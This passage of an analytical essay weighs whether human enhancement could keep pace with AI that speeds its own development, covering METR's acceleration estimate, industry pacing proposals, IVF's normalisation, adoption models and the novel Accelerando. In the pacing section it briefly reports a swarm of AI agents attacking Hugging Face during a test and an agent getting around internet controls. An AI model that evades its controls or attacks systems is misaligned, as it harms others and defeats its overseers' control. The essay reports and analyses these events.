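METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. METR was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models.

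The estimate warrants caution because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing this evidence would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from everything else.

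### Doubling times and IQ points

A doubling of AI time horizons every few months can't be compared directly with a gain of 7 IQ points every 25 years, because IQ points can't be converted into hours. A time horizon is a length of time that can double, while an IQ score records where someone stands relative to other people, so a score of 140 isn't twice a score of 70.

The two measures also cover different abilities. METR tests mostly software work, whereas IQ tests sample several kinds of reasoning and assume a human test-taker. A model might complete a 16-hour programming task and still fail at something most people find easy, such as Marcus's example of watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly. People have no obvious upper limit on their time horizon, because they can keep a project going for years.

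We can still compare how long each cycle takes. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. Even a company that produced one new model every five years would complete four cycles while the first enhanced children grew up.

We can also roughly compare embryo selection and AI by their effects on research. If parents selected embryos for a tenth of all children, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about a third, and those people would start work two decades later. METR estimates that one company's rate of progress doubled in about a year. Because that estimate covers a single company and a narrow kind of progress, I wouldn't compare the two figures directly. But AI's contribution could be several times smaller than METR estimates and still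 come long before those children started work.

### Could the gains run out?

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) makes the most developed case against runaway growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and Thorstad thinks such a strong assumption needs equally strong evidence. He cites a well-known 1960 model in which world population followed such a curve and became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion.

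One reason to expect progress to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. On average, each of the roughly 21 doublings took about 14% more research than the one before.

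Whether a 14% rise stops an improvement loop depends on how fast research effort grows. If each doubling of computing power also doubled the amount of useful research, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and the doublings would speed up. If each doubling added only 10% to useful research, the doublings would slow down. Thorstad is right that using machines as researchers doesn't make the problems easier, but his examples don't show how much extra research the machines would do.

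His other main reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. Suppose AI made one part of research 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Research as a whole would go twice as fast if that part had taken about 55% of the original research time. Making that part instantaneous would then raise the overall speed only from 2 to 2.2 times the original, so any large further gain would have to come from speeding up the remaining 45%.

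METR saw no significant bottleneck that would block progress over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident and its view changed several times during the investigation. A year without bottlenecks is weak evidence about the many cycles Thorstad has in mind, but AI may not need many cycles to overtake human enhancement. If Thorstad is right, AI might never cause a singularity, but it could still outpace enhanced people, because diminishing returns would slow enhancement too. One of his examples is medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

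### Fast and slow forecasts

Fast forecasts mostly extend recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possibilities: the trend could stall, people could keep control of the direction while AI does most of the work, or AI could take over the whole process of designing its successors. The company considers a stall unlikely.

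Naam expects much slower progress because the tasks that AI completes reliably inside companies are still short. Older surveys of researchers also suggest later dates. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. In another survey that year, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. Both surveys predate nearly all the systems METR has measured, so they are useful mainly as a deliberately slow case.

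Even in the slow case, human enhancement would have little time to take effect. A 25-year cycle of embryo selection that began today would end in about 2051 and would be the only one completed by 2070, for a gain of perhaps 7 IQ points. Enhancement could determine the pace of change only if AI stalled for several decades or if a method for adults turned out to be far more powerful than any now foreseeable.

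### Keeping up by working with AI

People can enhance themselves by using AI. A researcher with a good AI assistant is already an amplified human in Vinge's broad sense. If such teams always outperformed AI alone, people who use AI well would have the advantage, and machines wouldn't overtake them.

Chess is the usual test case, and Vinge proposed tournaments for teams of a person and a computer. Such teams beat the best programs for a while. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, argues that this was a brief stage, after which the human players added nothing, and that other fields are going the same way. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the stronger partner and to hurt when the AI was.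 Most of those experiments used systems that are now obsolete, but newer systems are stronger, which makes poor team results more common unless people learn when to defer to the AI.

More recent results come from ordinary work, where people can choose which tasks to give to AI. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 a year later. METR has reasons to suspect that these estimates are exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between how productive people felt and how productive they were, gave the lowest estimates.

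People also still contribute to AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to find the budget at which each stopped being cheaper than people. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value than people only on small budgets, though newer models may have changed the threshold.

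Some people hope to keep up by merging with machines. Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly", and Musk's Neuralink has a similar aim. Mowshowitz replies that a merge makes sense only if the human part improves the result, and that in chess it no longer does. His reply is persuasive for tasks with a clear measure of success, but weaker where part of the work is deciding what to aim for, because a person's preferences can matter even when their reasoning is slower. In that case, though, the merged person would contribute the goal while the machine did most of the thinking at its own speed. Because human output is only around 10 bits per second, this looks more like supervising an AI than becoming one.

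Competition doesn't affect every activity, and some could stay at a human pace indefinitely. Audiences still want to watch two people play chess, for example, and the game would lose its point if either player were connected to a computer. But in research, business and defence, customers and governments mostly want the result. The premise about advantage seems sound in those fields, and the faster route there determines how quickly the world changes for everybody else.

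### Attempts to slow AI down

The remaining premise, that nobody can hold everyone to the slower route, concerns what people will choose to do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They didn't ask for a pause, but for US government support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI describing a deadly race that no single participant is willing to leave.

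The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines valued the letter mainly for making the need for coordination common knowledge.

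Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first of these. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

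The heads of rival companies responded quickly, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI had already paused some work on its own. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after the July attack it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and work on its next model, Astra. The training pause lasted about two weeks. OpenAI announced another in September, after an agent got around its internet controls. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while, but they were responses to particular failures, and rivals didn't join them.

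President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company proposing the rules was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. American law is another obstacle, since courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions offer only partial protection and suggests that companies may need government help or new legislation.

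In at least one encouraging precedent, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for the new DNA technologies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* mentions the case but suggests that it probably won't apply to AI, because scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

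Since October the evidence has been mixed. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but METR's November report showed that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as before, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also published in November, Amodei outlined a law with risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help. He also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. In December, Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's safety standard is still far too low and that its strategy of leading by example encourages others to race too.

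Coordination may still be possible. The belief that nobody will slow down is partly self-fulfilling, which is why Schulman's point about common knowledge matters. But the proposals with the most support would provide far less time than enhancement would need. An extra year or two would help people adjust, but it is shorter than the six years a major law can take and only a small fraction of a childhood. Under Amodei's plan, AI would still set the pace, though a slower one, and he expects progress to still seem fast.

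### Halting AI and enhancing people first

A few writers would put human enhancement first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, have suggested making people more intelligent in the meantime so they could better solve the problem of controlling it. Their proposal directly contradicts the premise about enforcement, and the halt would give enhancement the time it lacks.

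The main difficulty is how long the halt would have to last. If it began today and relied on embryo selection, the first children selected would start research careers in the late 2040s, with an average advantage of about 7 IQ points. Every country capable of building advanced AI would have to comply until then, through several changes of government. Computer hardware might keep improving, which would make a secret project cheaper each year and could make AI progress more abrupt if the halt ended. Iterated embryo selection might produce a much larger gain in one generation, but scientists can't do it yet. A drug or implant that worked on adults would shorten the wait, but it would have to be invented first.

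A halt would also delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he notes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people whom AI could have saved would die during a 25-year halt. Supporters can answer that losing control of AI would do more harm, so the disagreement depends largely on how likely that is and whether enhancing human intelligence would make it less likely. Enhanced people might be better at controlling AI, but they might also be better at building it, and some would have strong reasons to start before the halt ended.

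## Does the adoption of past products show that enhancement would feel ordinary?

A gradual singularity requires technology to advance slowly and each enhancement to come to seem ordinary before the next one arrives, a process known as normalisation. Some writers expect this to happen because people feared earlier technologies, then bought them and stopped thinking about them. If they are right, enhancement could change people enormously without anyone feeling that something extraordinary was happening.

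### Three arguments from familiarity

In *Your Posthumanism Is Boring Me* (2010), the futurist Jamais Cascio argues that altered genomes and implants disturb people only while they belong to the future. Once they are on sale, they become fashionable, then common, then dull. People will have heard about them for years before they arrive, and the real products will have faults, so it will be hard to see them as either miraculous or threatening. His main example of this pattern is IVF. He also thinks augmentation is as old as humanity, since thrown weapons extended our strength and writing extended our memory.

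The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more mathematical argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). On a chart of exponential growth with linear axes, the most recent stretch looks almost vertical wherever the chart ends. Somebody drawing it in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly therefore calls the singularity a mirage that moves along with us. He adds that people couldn't perceive such a transition from inside it. To illustrate this, he imagines cavemen around a fire, one of whom tells the others that they are all talking, but can't get them to see what he means.

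Altman relies on recent experience with AI. People who were amazed that a program could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He expects people to adapt to almost anything, as they adapted to new kinds of work after the industrial revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago might think many of today's jobs are fake, but the people doing them find them important.

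### Is there a special point on the curve?

Kelly is right that if an ability doubles every ten years, each decade of the curve has the same shape, apart from the scale. Ray Kurzweil, whose charts Kelly was criticising, accepted in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that a smooth curve can still become explosive once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. This changed far more of the world, even though the two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart.

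This is a good reply because the thresholds that matter to people don't have to appear on the curve. Translators, for example, would notice when a program became cheaper than they are, even if a graph of machine ability showed nothing special at that point.

Kelly's claim also fails for growth that is faster than exponential. In the series whose doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, the curve reaches infinity in year 20. An observer in year 10 would expect the remaining doublings to take ten more years, and an observer in year 15 would expect them to take five. Both predict year 20, so the singularity doesn't move with the observer as a mirage would. Real growth would stay finite, but there would still be a particular period when it became too fast to follow.

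Part of the quarrel was about Kurzweil's chart of major events in the history of life and technology, which had two logarithmic axes. The blogger Kevin Drum extended its straight line to the present, which seemed to show that the singularity was happening now. Kurzweil rightly called the extension invalid. The chart counts time backwards from the present, and a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so events appear to come ever faster as they approach whatever date its maker treats as the present. This also makes the chart poor evidence that a singularity lies ahead.

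Kelly's other claim, that nobody inside a transition can perceive it, is plausible for language, which presumably developed over so many generations that no speaker lived through the whole change. It is less convincing for changes within a single lifetime. Altman, for example, begins his essay by announcing that the takeoff has started, so he thinks he can see the supposed transition from inside it. Kelly also cites the technology writer Esther Dyson, who compared the singularity to waking up, because a dreamer doesn't know that waking is possible. But waking can take seconds, so if a transition is invisible from inside, it could be invisible at any speed. People then couldn't judge how fast things were changing by whether life felt ordinary.

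### Getting used to AI, or ignoring it

Mowshowitz doubts that people have got used to even the AI they already have. He thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy, taking a few easy benefits without noticing how much more is possible. Writing in 2025, he admitted that he hadn't found the time to work out everything the latest models could do for him. In a human-paced change, people have to understand and judge each step, but someone who ignores a step can feel calm without doing either.

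Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. Nobody adapts to being killed or to losing the resources needed to survive, and no amount of adapting lets a person compete with something sufficiently more capable. Earlier technologies were tools that let people do more, so people always had new work to do. A superintelligent AI could do the new work too. Altman answers that people are hard-wired to care about each other and will keep making things for each other. Mowshowitz accepts an exception for activities that count only if a human does them, but he doesn't see why most work would be like that.

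Altman reassures his readers that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points out that people also did these things in 1000 BCE. People have kept doing them through the upheavals of recorded history, so the fact that they would continue doesn't show that a transition would feel manageable.

### What happened with IVF

IVF is a useful test of Cascio's argument because the fears, the first birth and the later spread are all well documented. In 1972, according to Smithsonian Magazine, a cover story in the British magazine *Nova* suggested that test-tube babies were "the biggest threat since the atom bomb". James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that "all hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world". Cascio presents this prediction as part of the reaction to the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby,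 on 25 July 1978, but Discover's *The IVF Panic* traces it to testimony Watson gave to a congressional committee in 1974.

The public reaction to the baby herself was much calmer. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. According to Kiefer, in *Gallup Brain*, 93% had heard about it, 60% were in favour of IVF and 28% were against. Asked whether they would use IVF themselves if they wanted a child and couldn't have one otherwise, 53% said they would. The question about being for or against IVF gave a reason for each answer (it was "not natural", or it would help infertile couples), which may have influenced some replies.

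British newspapers were mostly positive too. Dow (2018), in *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, collected more than 140 articles published that year in the national dailies and looked most closely at the *Daily Mail*, which had exclusive access to the parents. Its journalists presented Lesley and John Brown, a cheese-factory worker and a lorry driver, as a devoted and hard-working couple who only wanted an ordinary family. Dow argues that this framing helped normalise IVF quickly because readers associated it with ordinary people. The ethical debate over embryo research came mainly in the 1980s, after IVF already had a friendly public image.

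Most of the approval for IVF came before anyone had time to become familiar with it, which counts against Cascio's claim that familiarity replaces fear. In Australia, support for IVF to help infertile married couples was already 77% in 1981, the year when IVF births there began in earnest. By 2001, after twenty years of familiarity, it had risen 9 percentage points to 86%, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification, complains that people who say "we'll get used to" designer babies are rewriting the history of IVF. The polling supports this complaint. A sympathetic family and a healthy baby seem to have won more support for IVF than years of exposure did.

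### Slow spread or modest effect?

IVF has spread slowly. HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), a report by the UK's fertility regulator, puts it at 3.2% of British births in 2024, up from under 1.4% in 2004. In the United States it accounted for 2.6% of births in 2023, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025). The share is higher in some countries. *Natural procreative technology (NaProTechnology) for infertility* cites a figure of 12% from the Spanish Society of Fertility, though this covers all types of assisted reproduction.

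IVF spread slowly, which gave institutions time to respond. Britain set up its regulator in 1990, twelve years after Louise Brown was born, and IVF babies were still rare then. But the slow spread can't explain why Americans already approved of IVF in August 1978, when it had hardly spread.

IVF's modest effect is a better explanation. IVF changes how a child is conceived but gives the child no unusual abilities. Louise Brown has said that the doctors' first words when they examined her were "normal baby". Cascio described a fear that a line of "superbabies" would take over. IVF never produced any, so we can't learn from its history how people would have reacted to them. Embryo selection, with a claimed gain of about 7 IQ points, comes a little closer to that fear, and it is possible only because of IVF.

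Cascio could reply that superbabies would be disappointing too, and that it is hard to panic about a technology that often fails. IVF is still unreliable, and in 2024 about 30% of embryos transferred in British clinics led to a birth. But this only suggests that weak enhancements would feel ordinary. Enhancements would eventually have to be powerful to drive a singularity, and IVF doesn't show how people would react to those.

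### How products spread, and how births spread

Marketing researchers often describe the spread of a product with the Bass model, named after Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. It says that people adopt a product for two kinds of reason. Some decide independently, perhaps because of advertising. Others follow people who already have it. If *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have adopted so far, the share who adopt in the next year is roughly:

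new adopters = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *p* measures independent decisions, *q* measures the influence of existing adopters, and 1 − *F* is the share of people who haven't adopted yet. Typical values for past products are *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. At the start, when *F* is zero, people adopt at a rate of 3% a year. When 20% have the product, the rate is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2) × 0.8, or about 8.5% a year. The rate peaks at about 11% a year when 46% have adopted, then falls because fewer people are left to adopt. If adoption is continuous, the peak comes after ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years, or about 6.2 years.

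An enhancement given only at birth can't spread like this, however much people want it. In a stable population where everyone lives to exactly 80, each year's newborns make up one-eightieth of the total. Even if every newborn had the enhancement from the first year, the enhanced share would rise by only 1.25 percentage points a year.

| Years after launch | Typical product | Enhancement given to every newborn |
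|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 81% | 12.5% |
| 20 | over 99% | 25% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 80 | nearly 100% | 100% |

Parents wouldn't all choose the enhancement at once, but this would slow its spread only modestly. If its share of births followed the Bass curve, the average delay would be about seven years, and 41% of the population would have the enhancement after 40 years, compared with 50% if every newborn had it from the start. The pace depends much more on how long people live than on how quickly parents are persuaded. If only a tenth of newborns ever had the enhancement, the share of the population with it after 40 years would be 5%.

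This seems to favour a human-paced transition, since the population would change over several decades. But there could be a sharp break between children born a year apart. If every newborn had the enhancement from the year it was introduced, five years later an entire new school class would have it and nobody in the class above would.

The Bass model also assumes that the buyer uses the product and buys it once. With embryo selection, the parents choose but the child lives with the result. The model counts only adoptions, so a high value of *F* shows that most people have the product, but not whether they are comfortable with it.

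### AI has spread quickly without making people calmer

AI is in some ways a better test than IVF, because it increases what its users can do. It has also spread much faster than a typical product. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The Bass model of product adoption, with typical parameter values, predicts 9% after two years. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at one elite college had adopted it in the same period, and suggests this happened because students could use AI for free on devices they already had. Neither condition holds for a brain implant or a round of IVF.

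Use at work is harder to measure. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. But a Pew Research Center survey in late 2025 found that 21% of workers did at least some of their work with AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email might answer yes to one and no to the other.

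Companies have changed more slowly than these numbers suggest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that generative AI had modest effects on productivity and employment in national data compared with the gains in experiments. Companies may have to reorganise work, train staff and make other investments to get the full benefit, and some restrict the use of AI. These findings come from 2025 or earlier, and adoption has probably increased since.

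Surveys of attitudes toward AI give some reason to doubt that familiarity makes a technology feel ordinary. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that half of American adults are now more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% are more excited than concerned. Over that period AI went from a specialist technology to something that 31% of adults say they interact with several times a day. Four years of growing exposure haven't made the public as a whole calmer. Perhaps people are comfortable with the products they have but worried about what comes next, or perhaps most of the worry is among people who don't use them.

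### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread gradually, like electricity and the internet. They divide the process into three stages, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with an example from law. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion, which takes longest. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and useful products, since a model that scores well on a test may not help anyone until somebody builds something reliable around it.

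*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a disagreement over how quickly AI will spread through the economy. People who expect slow diffusion point to regulation, legal liability, infrastructure and the difficulty of changing organisations. They consider chatbot sign-ups a misleading measure of diffusion, which they would judge by how deeply the economy depends on AI. Those who expect fast diffusion reply that very capable systems could help remove these obstacles, for instance by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace. The lack of large economic effects so far doesn't show which side is right, since electricity took decades to raise measured productivity and still transformed industry.

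In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. The essay objects that they move too quickly from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. It argues that a transformation "can be slow and still be categorically different". This seems logically right, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the speed of economic change but wrong about where it leads. However, the argument doesn't show that AI is in fact different in kind.

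Their argument has another limit when applied to a singularity, because an improvement loop doesn't require diffusion through the whole economy. It could run inside a few AI companies, which adopt their own models as soon as they finish them, while other businesses, such as law firms, are still arranging staff training. Slow diffusion would delay the effects on most people's lives, but the technology would keep getting more powerful in the meantime.

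The case for slow diffusion is stronger for human enhancement, because implants need surgeons and regulatory approval, and genetic enhancement needs a new generation. These delays would help each change feel ordinary, but an enhanced mind would still be a different sort of thing from a new appliance.

### When the product changes the buyer

A person who buys a dishwasher can judge it afterwards by much the same standards as before, but an enhancement that alters mood, memory or judgement also alters the person judging it. Suppose a drug makes people less anxious and nearly everyone who takes it is glad they did. The drug may have improved their lives, but it may also have removed the unease that would have made them notice a problem, and their satisfaction would look the same in both cases.

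Some existing products already have a mild version of this effect. Altman gives the example of social media feeds, which serve people's short-term preferences so well that they override what people want in the long term. Feeds are now ordinary, so a product can become normal even while it works against what its users want in the long term.

Reversible enhancements are easier to assess. Someone can take a pill on some days and not on others, and compare what each is like. Nobody can do this with a change made before birth, or with an implant after the brain has reorganised itself around it. Buyers can usually return a product, but after a permanent enhancement, the person who might have wanted to return it no longer exists.

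### Familiar doesn't mean unchanged

Even if enhanced people felt ordinary, this wouldn't show that they had stayed the same. Continuity depends on how their present condition relates to an earlier one, and people can get used to a condition very different from the one they started in. A man who goes deaf over twenty years may get used to each small loss of hearing.

Cascio writes that people with altered genomes and greatly extended lives will find it all "boringly normal" and "very, very human". If "human" means whatever people have come to accept, this is true of any change they accept, including one their ancestors would have hated, and we learn very little from the prediction about what would last. If the word means something more definite, such as particular abilities or ways of caring about one another, Cascio needs to show that these would survive, and the fact that people find their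 lives normal isn't evidence that they would. For the same reason, people could accept each step without noticing that they had lost a great deal.

### Adoption under pressure

A couple who can conceive without IVF lose nothing when their neighbours use it. Enhancements of intelligence or stamina would be different, because a student or worker who refused them might fall behind those who accepted. Altman's phrase "table stakes" suggests this, since in business it means the minimum needed to compete. Cascio comes close to the same point when he asks readers to imagine competing without weapons, fire or writing against people who had them.

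In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (2016), the historian Michael Bess predicts that enhancement will keep raising the standard of "normal" performance, so people will need constant upgrades to stay competitive. He compares this to successive versions of software: "Humans 95, Humans XP, Humans 10." In his lecture *Your Grandchildren Redesigned* (2017), he warned that this could blur the boundary between a person and a product. New York Moves' *Redesigned* (2016) raises his question about people who refuse enhancement, who might come to resemble obsolete technology. Mowshowitz similarly compares refusing enhancement to refusing to own a phone or computer, except that the computer would also be competing for the person's job.

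Upgrades give adults a way to catch up, but people enhanced before birth would be stuck with the version available when they were conceived. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, calls the result an "enhanced rat race", in which each enhanced cohort risks losing out to the next. The harm would depend on how much each cohort improved on the last. IQ scores rose by about 7 points in a generation (the Flynn effect) without making parents unemployable, but a method that produced much larger gains with each cohort could leave people out of date in their thirties.

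Bess also disputes the historical comparison. He says people had centuries or longer to develop new values and habits as they adapted to metal tools, farming and mechanical power. He expects the changes from enhancement and AI to take four or five decades, or a century at most. Bess thus counts mechanical power as a slow change, whereas Altman cites the industrial revolution as evidence that people adapt quickly. Both could be right that people adapted in the end, but if it took several generations, the example gives little support to the hope that people could adapt comfortably within one. Bess concludes that society should postpone radical self-modification until it has had time to judge the consequences, though the competition he describes would make postponement hard to sustain.

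Competition also makes adoption figures harder to interpret. Suppose 100 students compete for ten places at a medical school, and a drug raises everyone's exam score by the same amount. The first to take it gain an advantage, so the others follow. Once all 100 take it, the ten who get in are the same ten who would have got in without it, and everyone has to pay for the drug and put up with its side effects. If the drug also helps them learn more medicine, future patients benefit, but 100% adoption still doesn't show that the students wanted it for any reason other than competition.

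In the Bass model, *q* covers every way existing adopters influence others, so envy, admiration and fear of losing a job can all produce the same curve. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people who had the enhancement whether they would give it up if everyone else did too.

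## What can science fiction contribute to the argument?

Nobody has ever sold an enhancement strong enough to drive a singularity, so no past product shows how people would react to one, but novelists have invented many. Cascio expects enhancements to move from stories into catalogues and then become dull. The novel that comes closest to a model of a gradual singularity follows much of this pattern, and it ends badly for nearly everyone. A novelist can follow one family through eighty years of change and describe how each step felt, which no survey or growth curve can do, but the novelist also chooses the outcome.

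### *Accelerando*, decade by decade

Charles Stross (2005) assembled *Accelerando* from stories he wrote between 1998 and 2003. The book follows Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber, her son Sirhan and a robot cat called Aineko. Most of its nine chapters are set about a decade apart.

| Time | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2010s | Researchers upload lobsters' nervous systems, one neuron at a time | Manfred takes in over a megabyte of text a day to keep up |
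| 2030s | Processors far outthink all human brains combined | Teenagers with implants are brighter than their parents |
| 2040s | Swarms of computers replace the planet Mercury | Four people in five join the change |
| 2050s | Self-aware corporations overtake humanity | Hundreds of millions have given up their bodies |
| 2070s | "Economics 2.0" replaces capitalism | People share the solar system with about a thousand other intelligent species |
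| 2080s | Posthumans prepare to dismantle Earth | Refugees move to floating cities on Saturn |
| Centuries later | Vast minds fill the old solar system | Families live near a distant failed star |

Stross called the first three chapters "Slow Takeoff", and by Bostrom's definition the whole transition is slow, since it takes decades. It is human-paced only at the start. Around 2020 the number of microprocessors doubles every 14 months, so it grows about 35-fold in the six years that a major law can take. By the 2030s it doubles every twenty million seconds, or about seven and a half months, and would grow about 700-fold in the same six years.

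Enhancement becomes ordinary for some of the characters. Amber has grown up with implants that feel as natural to her as lungs or fingers. But most of the teenagers on her ship have run away from parents who can't cope with children brighter than themselves, so the young barely notice a change their parents find alien. Greater intelligence doesn't make people wiser. By the 2040s genius counts as a basic right in rich countries, but the decade brings new cults and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Anyone who hopes enhanced people would judge each new step better than we can is assuming they'd be wiser as well as more intelligent.

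In the end, competition displaces people. Economics 2.0 allocates resources better than markets do, and Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) highlights Stross's joke that it "eats the original conscious instigators". People can take part only after "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Those who refuse live in a society that is richer than any in our history but desperately poor compared with its neighbours. They have had decades of warning, but it hasn't given them a better option.

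*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends Stross's novel to people who expect a slow takeoff but picture only its early, comprehensible part. They imagine many powers keeping each other in check with good defensive technology while something like the present economy continues. The blogger thinks this world is unlikely, but values the novel because Stross at least worked out what might happen in such a world decades later.

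The blogger also doubts that traditional humans would survive as well as they do in the book, because a single posthuman or alien that wanted all available matter could wipe them out. In the comments, one reader recalled Stross's explanation that advanced minds stay near their star, where communication is fastest, because anyone who leaves even briefly falls hopelessly behind. The reader didn't believe this, since a distant star system could still be worth claiming if its value passed back through a chain of contracts, each maturing only slightly later than the one before. The apparent happy ending therefore depends on an economic assumption that is easy to challenge.

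### Stross's reply

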